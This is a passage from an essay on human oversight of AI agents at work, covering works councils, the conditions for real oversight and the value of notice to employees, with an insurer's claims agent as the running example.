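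Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the promise of human oversight can make officials more comfortable with a faulty system. Green would require an organisation to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. The insurer could test this fairly easily by adding 100 closed claims with deliberately wrong proposals to the ordinary queue over a month and counting how many the department corrected. In Germany it would need the works council's agreement, and it should not share individual handlers' results with their managers.

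Human review can still be worthwhile. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. The handlers would therefore do the most good by focusing on the claims where the agent is weakest, such as water damage, and an insurer that spreads their attention evenly over 432 claims a day is probably wasting some of it.

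Most of these experiments involved one person looking at one recommendation, whereas an agent's proposal follows many steps. A proposal to pay €4,000 can look reasonable even if the agent read the wrong policy at the second step. A claims handler with eight other claims waiting would have to open the log to notice the error. A good log, however, gives the handler more to check than a radiologist gets from a score alone.

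*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some early evidence on how people supervise agents, based on the use of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out all its actions without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and interrupting. The data do not show how many mistakes they missed, and programmers have an advantage over claims handlers because they can run the code to see whether it works.

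Claims of up to €1,000 can only be checked by looking at a sample afterwards, which is cheap but means mistakes are found after the customer has received the wrong amount.

### Conditions for real oversight

Oversight is real when the people who receive information can use it to get a deployment changed, paused or stopped. If the employer provides everything the law requires but none of the recipients can affect what happens, compliance is only formal. The evidence suggests that four conditions separate real oversight from formal compliance, although no study has tested them one at a time.

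A works council has the most to gain while the employer is still choosing a system, but German employers are least likely to involve it then. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack argue that co-determination most needs to expand at the planning stage, because that is when companies make the key design decisions. The telecommunications council's two-year outlook is a practical way to address this. When the system is an agent, early involvement is useful but can't be sufficient.

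**Expertise.** New York allows an unusually direct comparison, because the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies as the department and found far more problems. The staff may have applied a stricter standard, but the department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. A works council that had the insurer's complete file but nobody to explain it would be in a similar position to the department. The right to an expert helps only if the council uses it, and five out of six councils in the Weizenbaum survey did not.

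**Power to delay.** An employer with a launch date has little reason to listen to people who cannot delay it. The French suspensions and the German right to withhold agreement both work by delaying deployment, even when the employer eventually gets its system. In the Weizenbaum figures, however, management ignored many councils that could have gone to court, so having this power is not always enough. Management may eventually stop taking it seriously if a council never uses it. A council can also delay a useful system as easily as a harmful one, and the insurer's customers might then wait longer for their money.

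The fourth condition is **information after launch**. The insurer's handlers depend on management's figures because, unlike the Commonwealth Bank's employees, they could not contradict management from their own experience of the work. The works council should keep its own copies, because audits in New York were overwritten. Of the four conditions, this one probably matters more for agents than it did for older software, because the system in use may no longer be the one the council approved.

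The conditions also depend on each other. A council with an excellent adviser and early access to the plans could negotiate a sensible limit of €1,000, but without figures after March it could miss that handlers were accepting 98% of the agent's proposals on everything else. Monthly figures would show this, but a council with no way to delay anything might be unable to stop the problem growing.

### What notice can achieve by itself

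Many workers will never have these conditions. The 15-person brokerage, for example, has no works council, no adviser and nobody who could go to court over a consultation. Telling its staff about an agent would still be worthwhile.

Notice lets people make their own decisions even if the employer does not change its plans. An employee who learns in January that an agent will handle policy renewals from March can look for another job or put off taking out a mortgage. Studies that measure only whether deployments changed would miss these decisions.

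Writing the notice can also be useful to the employer. Somebody at the brokerage has to ask the supplier for error rates to fill in that line, and may discover that the supplier has none. The owner also has to choose a person who can stop the agent, because the notice must name one. Some employers would probably change a setting or postpone a launch while writing the notice, though there is no good evidence on how many.

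Published notices reach people with more time and skill to analyse them than the intended recipients have. New York's 116 audits seldom helped a job seeker, but Gerchick and colleagues used them to show how much demographic information was missing and to propose better rules. A notice sent to only 15 employees lacks this benefit unless one of them passes it on to a union or a journalist. Legislators could extend the benefit to such notices by requiring employers to file a copy in a public register, with the security details removed.

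The main argument against relying on notice is that it can protect the employer more than the staff. Once the brokerage has announced that renewals are now automatic, it can tell an employee who complains about the remaining workload that everyone knew. Applicants in New York who did receive a notice were hardly better off, because the law does not require employers to offer a human reviewer unless another law does. Many would have had to give up the job to avoid the tool. The notice does help applicants with savings and other offers, who can realistically make that choice.
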